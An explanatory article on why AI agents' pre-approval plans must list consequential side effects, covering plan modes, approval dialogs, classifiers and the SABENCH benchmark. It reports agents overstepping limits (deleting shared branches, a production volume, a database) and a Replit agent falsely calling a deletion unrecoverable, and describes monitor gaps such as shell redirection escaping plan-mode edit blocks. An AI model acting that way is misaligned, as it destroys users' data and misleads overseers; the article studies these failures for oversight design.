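# Completeness of AI agents' action plans: why a plan that omits a side effect defeats the review built on it

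## What an agent's plan is and what approving it is meant to do

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model by itself only produces text, so a developer gives it a list of tools (read a file, run a command, send a message) and wraps it in a second program, called the harness. The harness detects requests to use a tool, known as tool calls, in the model's output. It carries out each call and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. The *Codex Manual*, OpenAI's handbook to its coding agent, describes a loop that calls the model, performs the file reads, edits and tool calls in its output, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels.

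An agent acts on the world through tool calls, some of which are irreversible, so people who use agents often want to know in advance what the agent will do. A plan is the description of intended actions that an agent submits for approval before acting. The reviewer, who approves or refuses the plan, is most often the user but sometimes a set of rules or another model.

Approving a plan is meant to catch misunderstandings while they are easy to correct, and to authorise the agent's changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's own incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. One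 line in a plan would have shown the user that the agent intended to delete the shared branches. Approval also lets the agent change things it could not change before, which is justified because somebody has considered the changes. A rough sketch is enough to catch misunderstandings, but authorisation needs a much fuller plan because the reviewer often considers only what is in it.

### One task from request to result

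Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and an administrator asks an agent to free some. The agent first uses tools to list the largest folders and read the settings of the logging service, the program that records what the company's other software is doing. These tool calls change nothing. The agent then writes a plan with three steps: delete logs older than 30 days, restart the logging service (which may still be holding deleted files open), and change one configuration file so that the disk fills more slowly. The administrator finds the plan sensible and approves it. The agent deletes the files, restarts the service, edits the configuration, checks the free space and reports success.

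Every step went as listed, but the plan left out two facts. The company's billing job reads those logs at the end of the month to work out what customers owe, and the service recorded no events for two minutes during the restart. The administrator might have approved the restart anyway, since a two-minute gap is harmless on many servers, though it is serious on one that records payments. If the administrator had known about the billing job, the obvious precaution would have been to copy the logs somewhere else first. Because the plan omitted both facts, the administrator had no reason to consider either question.

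### Plan modes and approval dialogs

Several coding agents support this kind of review with a plan mode, in which the agent may explore but should change nothing. The mode normally ends when the user approves a plan. In plan mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, runs shell commands to explore, and writes the plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program blocks edits to the source code until the user approves.

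Planning modes described as "read-only" vary in how strictly they prevent changes. This matters because an agent that can change things while it plans can cause effects before anyone has reviewed the plan. Armin Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined the implementation and found that the tools for writing files were still available during planning, and that repeated reminders in the prompt kept the agent from using them. Anthropic now documents an actual block, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. In those sessions, the agent again has only the instruction. xAI's *Plan Mode* notes that the company's agent rejects edit tools while planning, but that a shell command can still write to a file by redirecting its output.

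Google's Gemini CLI, another agent that runs in the terminal, works from a list of permitted tools instead. Google's *Plan Mode* allows reading, searching and asking the user questions, but allows writing only to Markdown files (plain text with formatting marks) in the folder for plans. OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent, has the strictest design of these. Its main agent hands planning to a second agent that has no tools for writing and so cannot attempt a write, as Bui (2026) explains in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. Bui had first tried switching the main agent into a restricted state, but it sometimes got stuck in that state until a person intervened.

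Ronacher found that Claude Code's planning phase produces an ordinary Markdown file with no structure beyond its wording. The prompt instructs the agent to include only its recommended approach, to give the paths of the critical files it will modify, and to keep the plan "concise enough to scan quickly" while leaving enough detail to work from. These instructions are sensible for a document that a busy person has to read, but they also encourage the agent to leave things out, and none of them requires it to say what else depends on those files.

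The programs don't check much either. According to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*, Gemini CLI checks that the plan file exists, is in the right folder and has content. xAI notes that its approval screen opens even for an empty plan. OpenDev's plans have more structure, with seven sections: goal, context, files to modify, new files, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. The billing job would belong in the risks section, if the planner had found out about it.

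The user then responds to the plan in a dialog, which in Claude Code offers three main choices. "Yes, and use auto mode" lets the agent work without routine prompts while a second model, the classifier, checks its actions. "Yes, manually approve edits" makes the user confirm each edit. "No, keep planning" sends the agent back with comments. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Google offers nearly the same choices: accept edits automatically, accept them manually, ask for changes, or cancel. In OpenDev, the user approves the plan or asks for a revision, and after approval the agent works with its full set of tools.

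Approving a plan in Claude Code or Gemini CLI switches the session to a permission mode that is the same whatever the plan contains. If the administrator in the disk-space case chooses auto mode, the classifier checks the agent's later commands against general criteria, such as whether they destroy data or go beyond the request. The agent can still change the three approved steps or add others, unless the classifier blocks the commands involved. When a script runs Gemini CLI with no user present, the program approves the plan automatically and carries it out in what Google calls YOLO mode, which does not stop for approvals.

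The companies present plan mode mainly as a way to prevent misunderstandings. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, stressed that the agent can now ask about the user's goals instead of guessing at them. xAI recommends its version for unclear requirements, ambiguous designs and high-impact restructuring. A short text plan is reasonable for these purposes, but problems start when approving it also authorises the agent's actions.

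Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on June 18, 2026, while enterprise licence holders and paying API customers would keep access. Its successor, Antigravity CLI, follows the same pattern. In Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, the user asks for a plan for a website that shows random quotations. The agent writes a plan file and summarises it under headings such as the collection of quotes, the server and the tests. The user opens the file and approves it, and the agent builds the site. A separate setting determines whether the agent must also ask before running each command.

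### Approving a plan and approving each action

The other way to supervise an agent is to approve its actions one at a time. The reviewer sees the exact command, with the file names filled in, just before it runs, which is better evidence than a sentence describing the same step. But the reviewer doesn't see the rest of the job around it, and there may be hundreds of such prompts in a day. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping.

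Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

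People seem to engage with plans in a way they don't with a stream of prompts, but the 39% is not a detection rate.

Someone who refuses a plan may just want a different design, and in Claude Code the button for refusing a plan is labeled "No, keep planning". Anthropic reports no matching experiment in which testers had to notice something dangerous in a plan, let alone something missing from one.

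A user can have both kinds of approval. An administrator who approves the disk-space plan and keeps manual prompts on will see the deletion command, including the folder, before it runs, and could catch a wrong folder. But the command contains no more information about billing than the plan did.

### The checks that may rest on a plan

Rules take the least effort of any check. Google lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that run when Gemini CLI leaves plan mode, and such a script could search the plan's text for protected folders. AWS recommends using fixed logic to sort operations by risk, so that reads go ahead freely, a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. It advises against leaving the sorting to a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, since hostile text could lead the model to rate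 the request as harmless. Such a rule would detect the word "delete" in the disk-space plan and send the plan to a person.

A second model can also review the plan. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic built into the company's Copilot agent. The critic runs on a different model from the one doing the work and looks for blind spots in plans, code and tests. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* reports that Copilot calls the critic automatically after drafting a plan. It also describes a problem the critic caught that closely resembles the one in the billing job. In NodeBB, a forum program, three files were still reading a stored value that the new code had stopped writing, which would have broken part of the email confirmation process without warning. The critic probably needed the code to find this, because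 a short plan might not have given it enough information.

Claude Code's classifier works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that they cannot sway it towards a bad decision, whereas someone reviewing a plan relies mainly on the agent's own account. By default, the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session and the deletion of files by age in shared scratch or cache folders, so it might well stop the log deletion even after the administrator had approved the plan. But in an earlier test on 52 real actions that had overstepped what users wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as the user's consent.

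A human reviewer brings knowledge that the rules and the models may lack. But the administrator may know that billing runs at the end of the month and still not think of it while reading a line about old logs. AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences along with the proposed action, and says that showing the action alone turns review into a formality. A trial run in an isolated copy of the system would also show the reviewer some observed effects.

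An approved plan may also be checked much later. AWS advises companies to log each approved operation, who approved it and when, and Google supplies a sample script that copies approved plans to cloud storage for organisations that must keep records. If the invoices are wrong at the end of the month, an auditor who opens the archived disk-space plan will find three steps and an approval, but no mention of billing.

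## Which effects a plan has to list

The plan in the disk-space case left out the lost billing records and the gap in the log, but it also left out many trivial effects. The agent changed the time stamps on some folders, added lines to the server's command history and used a little electricity. The administrator needed to know about the billing records and the gap, and would have been irritated to read about the time stamps. A rule for what belongs in a plan has to separate important effects from trivial ones.

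An effect is any difference, inside or outside the computer, between what happens when an action is carried out and what would have happened without it. Log entries that arrive while the agent works are therefore not its effects, but the entries that the restart prevented are. A side effect is an effect that is not part of the result the user asked for. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines it in nearly the same way for automated planners, as a change in the real world that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. A consequential effect is one that could change a reasonable reviewer's decision if the reviewer knew of it, even if the change is only to add a condition to the approval, such as copying the logs elsewhere first.

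A plan has to list the consequential effects, and these are not the same as the side effects. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the payment is the requested result, but the reviewer certainly wants to see the amount and the account. (Usage varies here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives buying tickets and sending emails as examples of side effects, though they are often exactly what the user wanted.)

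People who disagree about whether a plan should have mentioned an effect often confuse three questions: whether the agent intended the effect, whether anyone authorised it, and whether it matters to the decision. The agent intended the restart of the logging service, and the administrator authorised it. Nobody intended the two-minute gap, though approving the restart arguably authorised it. Nobody intended the loss of the billing data, or authorised it in any useful sense.

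A plan has to list every effect that matters, and this is the only test for what to include. If the test were intention, a plan could omit every unintended effect. Using authorisation as the test would be circular, because the reviewer reads the plan to decide what to authorise.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent writes a list of file names to a temporary file and deletes the file when the job is done. The agent intended this and the user didn't ask for it, but no reasonable reviewer would care. The reviewer would care a great deal if the file were a copy of the customer database in a folder that every account on the machine can read. On a server whose disk is nearly full, a large file could stop other programs from working even if it contained nothing private. So a list of effects that plans may omit can include temporary files only if it limits their size, contents and location.

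A calendar change is harder to classify. In one office task from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent has to move a review meeting with partners from outside the company to 11am. The test counts sending the partners new invitations as unauthorised. Plenty of users would disagree, since the partners need to know the new time, but others would want to phone them first. Those users have a reason to see the invitations in the plan, so the plan should list them whether or not sending them is authorised.

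Reading a password file is an effect under the definition above, and usually a consequential one, even though the file doesn't change. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title's term for unrequested changes to what people or machines know or believe. Many classifications, however, treat reading as harmless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of finance agents into twelve classes, puts reading in the lowest one and describes it as having no side effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats whatever an agent has learned as always reversible, because a program can cut the information out of the model's context (the text it is working from). That is fair if the only concern is how the agent will behave next, but by then the password may also be in a log or on the servers of the company that runs the model.

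If a deletion is supposed to be reversible, the reviewer needs to know that the undo works for that particular deletion. In 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, deleted a storage volume with a single call to the hosting company Railway. The backups were on the same volume, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that a deletion made in its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while one made through its API took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

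Agents also mistake reversible effects for irreversible ones. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database and told the user that nobody could restore it. A Replit spokesman told IT Brew that this was false (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026). An agent that writes "reversible" in a plan should therefore say how to undo the effect and by when. Even then, the effect may do some harm before anyone undoes it, as when PocketOS's customers spent hours without recent bookings.

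The last case is a harmless step that makes a later harmful one possible. Creating an access token, a string of characters that lets a program use a service, damages nothing. The PocketOS agent used a token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Issuing that token changed what other programs could do, and that change is an effect even if no program ever uses the token. Similarly, deleting an old backup does no harm unless a later step damages the original. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits later corrections, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. Almost any step makes some misuse possible, and a plan can't list every possibility. It should list those a reviewer might object to, such as the misuse of a token with administrator rights that stays valid after the job ends.

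### Comparing the criteria

Designers of agents use irreversibility as a criterion more often than any other, with good reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took the user substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair.

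Still, a rule to list only irreversible effects would include some trivial ones and omit some harmful ones. Nobody can unsend a routine confirmation email, but few reviewers need to know about one. A change to a price list could overcharge customers for a whole afternoon before someone reverses it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five reversibility classes and by default requests approval for three of them. It warns that an action may do serious harm even if someone can later compensate for it, so it does not offer the classes as a substitute for judging severity or authorisation.

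An effect on other people is a useful warning sign because those people never agreed to the plan. Such effects also tend to be harder to repair. Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. But an agent that wipes a user's only copy of a family archive affects nobody outside the household, and the user would obviously have wanted to know.

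Money has the advantage that a program can compare it with a limit. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant asked to book a business trip confirms a total budget of $4,000 before it starts. But a spending limit wouldn't have caught the billing problem, since deleting logs costs nothing at the time. A spending rule also needs a minimum below which costs can be ignored, because OpenAI notes that even generating text may use up the user's money.

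The threshold for listing a change to security settings should be lower than for other effects. Editing one line in a configuration file or ticking one box can determine what everyone can do afterwards. The finance classification puts changes to permissions near the top of its scale and delegation to another agent at the very top, because delegation can multiply whatever goes wrong.

The definition uses relevance to the reviewer's decision because it covers all of these, but a program can't simply look up what is relevant. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, where the user may prefer the dirt if going around the rug takes ten times as long. The paper treats tolerance of side effects as specific to the user, so the same dirty rug can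 matter much more to some users than to others.

The word "reasonable" in the definition removes some of this variation. It rules out the reviewer who cares about time stamps, but the answer still depends on the circumstances of the job, such as whether the server records payments. In practice, the other criteria work best as presumptions. If an effect is irreversible, reaches outsiders, costs more than a set amount or changes who can do what, the agent should list it unless there is a clear reason not to. If an effect meets none of these criteria, the agent still has to ask whether knowing about it might change the reviewer's decision.

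### Counting changed facts and counting lost abilities

Research on automated planning offers a more mechanical approach. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. In the simplest systems, a state is a set of facts, called fluents, each of which is true or false. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can be taken, and it makes some facts true and others false. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) used this setting to define three kinds of side effect that a program can count.

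A fluent side effect is a fact that differs between the start and the end of the plan although the goal did not call for the change. A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan ran and can no longer reach it by any route. A policy side effect occurs when another agent can no longer reach its goal by following a particular policy, meaning a rule for which action to take in each state. For lost goals, the score of a plan is

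score = sum of w(g, i) over every listed goal g that agent i can no longer reach,

where the weight w(g, i) can stand for how important the goal is or how likely agent i is to want it. The score for policies works the same way.

In their example, a robot truck has to drive across a grid to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, its oil cuts the animals off from all three, so the plan scores 3 with every weight set to 1. The truck can also clean up to three cells. If it cleans well-chosen cells as it goes, only the wood remains out of reach, and the score falls to 1. But the raccoon can't take the path it had planned to the fountain, so the same plan scores 2 for policies, one for the wood and one for the raccoon's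 original path.

Counting the facts a plan changes is a poor way to judge its side effects here. In the experiments, an ordinary plan changed 17 facts beyond the goal. The plan with the fewest changes altered 13 and still blocked all three animal goals. Oil on a cell that no animal needs counts as much as oil on the only path to the tree, so a planner can lower the count without helping any of the animals.

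The count also compares only the start with the end. In the disk-space case, the logging service is running both before and after the plan, so the count misses the two-minute gap from the restart unless the system has a separate fact for the missing records. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can't detect a broken vase if it has no fact for whether the vase is broken.

Counting lost goals is closer to what a reviewer cares about, but somebody has to supply the list of goals. If the list omits "work out this month's invoices from the logs", deleting the logs scores zero. The measure also records only whether a goal is still reachable, so an hour's detour for the raccoon scores zero if it can still reach the fountain. Counting lost policies registers the detour, but it requires knowing how others intend to act, and without suitable weights a trivial detour counts as much as a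 ruined plan. Both measures consider only what others can do immediately after the plan finishes, and neither accounts for others acting while it runs.

All three can miss effects on what people believe. In the kitchen simulations of Klassen and colleagues, a robot moves dishes to a different cupboard from the one where a person expects them. The dishes are still within reach, so the goal measure shows no loss, but in one version the person looks in only one cupboard and never completes the task. In another, the robot knocks over a "wet floor" sign, and the person slips. When the researchers gave the robot a reward that accounted for what the person could observe, it put the dishes back and went round the sign. The researchers had written the possible human behaviours by hand, which nobody could do for a whole company.

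These measures are designed to help a program choose between plans, not to tell a reviewer what a plan will do, but they do suggest how to write an entry in the list. "Removes 412 files" describes only changed facts, but an administrator can make a decision from "Billing can no longer calculate this month's invoices" because it describes a lost ability.

### Unauthorised writes in SABENCH

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduced SABENCH, a benchmark (a standard test) that measures how often agents make changes nobody authorised while doing ordinary office work. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, built from 47 templates. Each task comes with a starting state, a goal and a set of authorised writes, a write being any successful action that changes the data. The benchmark defines collateral damage as the writes that fall outside that set:

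collateral damage = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit).

Here W is the set of writes the agent made, and the backslash means "except those in". A_explicit contains the writes the user authorised. A_implicit is a very small allowance for bookkeeping, which lets an agent mark a message as read if it also replies to it, forwards it or otherwise handles it. A fixed program, not a language model, replays the writes and compares them with the authorised set.

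The tasks contain four families of trap:

| Trap | Example of a request | Unauthorised write | Share of runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwarding one without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Mis-targeting | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or look-alike email | 7.8% |
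| Cascade harm | Move a meeting that includes outside partners | Sending them unrequested invitations | 6.5% |

Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised writes in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included unauthorised writes, and a test that checked only whether the goal was met would have passed them.

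The 12.8% includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions, so the benchmark automatically counts their goals as met. These tasks, where the agent should have asked before writing anything, account for 192 of the 252 runs that combined a met goal with an unauthorised write. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorised write, which is the better estimate of how often an agent does what the user clearly asked but also does something unauthorised.

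In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint, and the ticket system holds a linked ticket about the same complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then commented on the ticket too. The rate of unauthorised writes was 22.1% on tasks with linked objects, such as a recurring series of meetings, and 21.0% on tasks with related records in several tools, about twice the rate on other tasks. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Skill at the task explains little of this variation. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, but their rates were 23.9% and 7.5%.

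By design, SABENCH classifies effects by whether they were authorised, not by whether they matter. A stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer, although a separate label shows that about half of the runs with collateral damage had effects visible outside the workspace. The program does not count reads, so an agent could search every mailbox without penalty.

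People can also disagree about what is authorised. When three people judged 106 of the possible writes, they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark in 72 cases.

SABENCH does not measure omissions from a submitted plan either. The agents in its main test submitted no plans, so the 15.2% is not the share of plans that leave something out. A smaller experiment on 115 of the riskier tasks comes closer, because one version of the prompt told three models to list all their intended writes before making any. With that prompt, the share of runs with unauthorised writes fell from 24.3% to 13.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The smaller drops for GPT-5.4 (18.3% to 13.0%) and Kimi K2.5 (25.2% to 20.0%) could be chance. The scoring program checked the writes but not the lists, so the results don't show whether the models had listed their unauthorised writes.

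### Setting the threshold

A plan that lists every effect can be worse than a shorter one, because a reviewer may miss a harmful effect among the harmless ones. A modest coding job can involve hundreds of file operations, and a person who has scrolled past 300 harmless lines is unlikely to read line 301 with much attention. Attention fades in the same way over a long run of approval prompts.

The objection is right about exhaustive lists, and the definition of a consequential effect already allows for omissions. But without a written threshold, the agent decides anew in each plan which effects to leave out. A reviewer who finds no mention of outside recipients then can't tell whether there are none or whether the agent thought them too minor to mention. An explicit threshold removes that particular doubt. It might require the agent to list any deletion of data that existed before the job,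 any message that leaves the company, any spending above $50, any change to permissions, and anything that another person or program will no longer be able to do. It might exempt small temporary files that contain no private data and that the agent removes.

The measured rate of collateral damage depends heavily on which writes count. It halved, from 15.2% to 7.6%, when *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted only the unauthorised writes that people outside the workspace could see. The same experiment that asked models to list their writes also tested a narrower instruction, which was to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside or to anything the user had not named. This cut the rate by 52% to 71%, more than the full list did for any of the three models. Part of the difference surely comes from the stopping, and the models met the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often.

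A threshold also lets a plan group similar effects. The reviewer of an email clean-up doesn't need a separate line for each of 4,000 old promotional messages, but does need to see which newsletters the agent will cancel. In OpenAI's version of this task, the assistant offers to show the user the list of newsletters first, and to archive the old messages instead of deleting them. Archiving gives the reviewer less to worry about, so the plan can be shorter without hiding anything.

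## What it means for a plan to be complete

Once a threshold fixes which effects matter, completeness has an exact definition. Let S be the set of starting situations the plan may meet, and E(s) the set of effects that carrying it out can have in situation s. Let C be the set of consequential effects and D the set of effects the plan declares. The plan is complete if

E(s) ∩ C ⊆ D for every s in S.

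A plan is complete if, whatever situation the agent starts in, it lists every effect that both occurs and matters. Omitting one such effect in one situation makes the plan incomplete.

The disk-space plan fails this test because the loss of this month's invoices was in both E(s) and C but not in D. The same three steps would not have caused that loss on a server with no billing job, so a reviewer can't judge completeness from the text of a plan alone.

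### Situations, thresholds and level of detail

Whether a plan is complete depends on what S includes. An agent may inspect a server on Monday and run its plan on Friday, when the server is in a different state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, then puts the vendor on a blocklist before the agent acts. The database command is the same, but the situation in which the company approved it no longer exists. S therefore has to include changes that could plausibly happen between approval and execution. It can't include every conceivable event, such as a disk failing at the wrong moment, because then no plan of readable length would be complete.

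An agent may also carry out the same plan differently from one run to the next, or stop halfway. E(s) therefore has to include the effects of every possible run, such as one in which the agent deletes the logs and crashes before the restart.

Whether a plan is complete depends on the threshold above which an effect matters. A plan that omits a $30 charge is complete if spending matters only above $50, but incomplete if it matters above $20.

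Whether an effect counts as being in D depends on how detailed the plan is. Zhang and colleagues compare approved database changes with observed ones at either of two levels of detail. The coarser comparison covers the type of operation, the table and the number of writes. An agent that marked the wrong invoice as paid would pass this comparison, because the approved change was also one update to the invoice table. The finer comparison also covers which record changed and its new value, so it would catch the mistake.

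Broad steps cause a similar problem. An agent could carry out "free some space in the log folder" by deleting the logs, compressing them or moving them elsewhere. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017), which deals with planners that refine broad steps into specific ones, defines a "must literal" as a fact that holds at the end of every successful execution of a step, whatever the planner chooses later. More free space in the folder would be a must literal here, but the loss of the logs would not, because the agent could compress them instead. A plan that listed only the certain effects would therefore omit the possible loss of the logs, which is the effect the administrator most needs to know about. To be complete, the plan has to list the possible effects of the later choices or commit to one choice now.

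As a workable rule, an entry is detailed enough if it would lead the reviewer to the same decision as a full description of the effect.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, apply almost the same condition to agents that modify their own prompts, tools and settings. Each modification comes with a list of the parts of the system it may affect. A separate program runs the modification from many starting states and works out the effects from before-and-after snapshots and a record of the execution. It then requires all of them to be on the list. Nobody can test every situation, so the program samples. A modification has to pass in at least 19 of 20 states that resemble the ones used in development, and in at least 19 of 20 that differ from them in structure. (To pass, the agent must also be able to undo the modification.)

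The researchers tested the program on 300 deliberately incomplete lists and 300 complete ones. It detected every omission and raised no false alarms. But all the effects in these tests were in parts of the system that the program tracks, such as settings, tools and files. It couldn't detect that a billing job on another machine had lost its input.

### Coverage and precision

A plan that says "This may change any file, send any message and spend any amount" is complete by the definition, because no effect can fall outside the list. It is also useless, since the reviewer can't tell from it whether the agent is about to clean up a disk or empty a bank account.

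Researchers who build programs to analyse other programs have the same problem but use the words differently. They call an analysis "sound" if it covers everything the analysed program could do, which is what completeness means for plans. They use "complete" to mean, roughly, that everything the analysis reports is true. *Static Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, uses the phrase "trivially sound" for an analysis that reports everything.

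Useful tools give up some soundness to avoid this. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in the field, reports that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs deliberately left something out. JavaScript's eval command, for instance, runs any text as code. A tool could assume that eval might do anything, but its results would then be too vague to use. Many tools instead assume that eval does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. A planning agent faces much the same choice with a step such as "run the project's build script".

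A plan therefore needs precision as well as coverage. For a single run,

coverage = consequential effects that occurred and were in the plan / all consequential effects that occurred

precision = declared effects that occurred / all declared effects.

In the disk-space case, suppose the plan's stated reason for the restart was that it might free space held by deleted files, but the service turned out not to be holding any.

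| Effect | In the plan | Occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Logs older than 30 days are gone | Yes | Yes |
| New logs fill the disk more slowly | Yes | Yes |
| The restart frees space held by deleted files | Yes | No |
| The service records no events for two minutes | No | Yes |
| Billing can't calculate this month's invoices | No | Yes |

Four consequential effects occurred and the plan declared two of them, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The plan declared three effects and two of them occurred, so precision is 2/3, or 67%.

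Precision below 100% in one run isn't necessarily a fault, because a complete plan has to allow for every situation in S and each run meets only one of them. The service could easily have been holding deleted files, so the entry was reasonable. A run proves that a plan is incomplete if it produces an effect the plan omits, but full coverage in one run doesn't prove that the plan is complete.

Zhang and colleagues require a perfect score on both measures, which is reasonable for a database update whose result the application can compute in advance. Their system requires the observed changes to match the approved ones exactly, so an approved change that doesn't happen also counts as a mismatch. Sah and colleagues also discourage padding, but they do it by making each extra entry on the list add to what the agent must show it can restore.

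Coverage is a poor guide to how much an omission matters. The disk-space plan's coverage would have risen to 75% if it had mentioned just one of the two effects it left out, the two-minute gap or the invoices. For a company that has to bill its customers, the plan that mentioned the invoices would be far better.

The count also depends on how the agent divides its entries. If it had listed the deletion separately for each of ten log folders, the plan would have declared 11 of 13 effects and scored 85%, with the invoices still missing.

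Weights help with both problems. If losing the invoices is 97 times as bad as each of the other three effects, the original plan's weighted coverage is 2%, which describes the plan much better. But somebody has to know about an effect before giving it a weight, so weighted coverage is useful to a developer comparing agents on test cases with known effects, but not to the administrator reading the plan.

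### Truth, correctness, reasoning and adherence

Every sentence in the disk-space plan was true, and a reviewer who checked each line against the server would have found nothing wrong.

Auditors treat truth and completeness as separate properties of a company's accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for audits of American public companies, distinguishes "existence or occurrence", which includes whether recorded transactions really happened, from "completeness", which is about whether the accounts include all the transactions they should. An auditor can check that a recorded sale took place by starting from the record and looking for the delivery, but to find unrecorded sales, the auditor has to start from the deliveries. Checking a plan line by line is like starting from the record, so it can't find the billing job.

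American securities law distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. According to Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that one anti-fraud rule covers only half-truths, in a case about a company that had allegedly concealed how a shipping regulation would affect its subsidiary. A half-truth, in the Court's words as quoted by JD Supra, tells "the truth only so far as it goes" and leaves out a critical qualification. "Delete the old logs, which no administrator has opened for a month" would be a half-truth, because it suggests that nobody needs them. The actual plan didn't mention who used the logs, which is closer to a pure omission. Completeness is stricter than the legal rule because it excludes both, since either one leaves the administrator without the same information.

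A complete plan can also be a bad one. "Delete the logs, after which billing can't calculate this month's invoices" includes the worst effect and is still a terrible idea. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for checking agents' plans before they run, includes a plan for cancelling a flight reservation. The plan is code that spells out each call, but it has no call to check that the passenger hasn't already flown. The system rejects it because its rules require that check before any cancellation. The plan is wrong even though its reviewer knows that the agent will cancel the booking. An incomplete plan, on the other hand, can still be the right thing to do.

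An agent's reasoning is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its choice. This is separate from whether its plan is complete. An agent could list every effect of deleting the logs but give a false reason for deleting them. It could also report its reasoning accurately and still omit the billing job because it never found out that the job existed.

Plan adherence is the property people are most likely to confuse with completeness, because both involve comparing a plan with a run. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which evaluates how well an agent's goals, plans and actions fit together. Separate language-model judges score each aspect from 0 to 3. The adherence judge gives a 3 if the agent carried out every planned step in full and in order, or had a good reason for any deviation. It doesn't assess the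 plan's quality, so an agent that follows a flawed plan perfectly gets a high score. The disk-space agent would get a 3. The judge can deduct points for unplanned actions, but not for an unlisted effect of a planned action.

The framework also has a judge for plan quality. It checks whether the steps are clear, necessary and feasible with the available tools, but none of its criteria concerns side effects. When it scores an initial plan, it is also instructed to ignore anything that happened during the run. The disk-space plan would probably score well with this judge too.

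Jia and colleagues found that adherence and quality are largely separate. On a set of records from research agents, the two judges agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on which runs had failures (Cohen's kappa was 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Some measures of adherence ignore extra actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, use a program that counts a plan's structure as kept if the agent carried out the declared steps in order, whatever else it did between them. If the plan was to delete the logs and then restart the service, an agent that also emailed every customer in between would pass. Adherence figures for coding agents, such as those in *From Plan to Action* (2026), are useful for other purposes, but they don't show whether a plan was complete.

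### Declared unknowns

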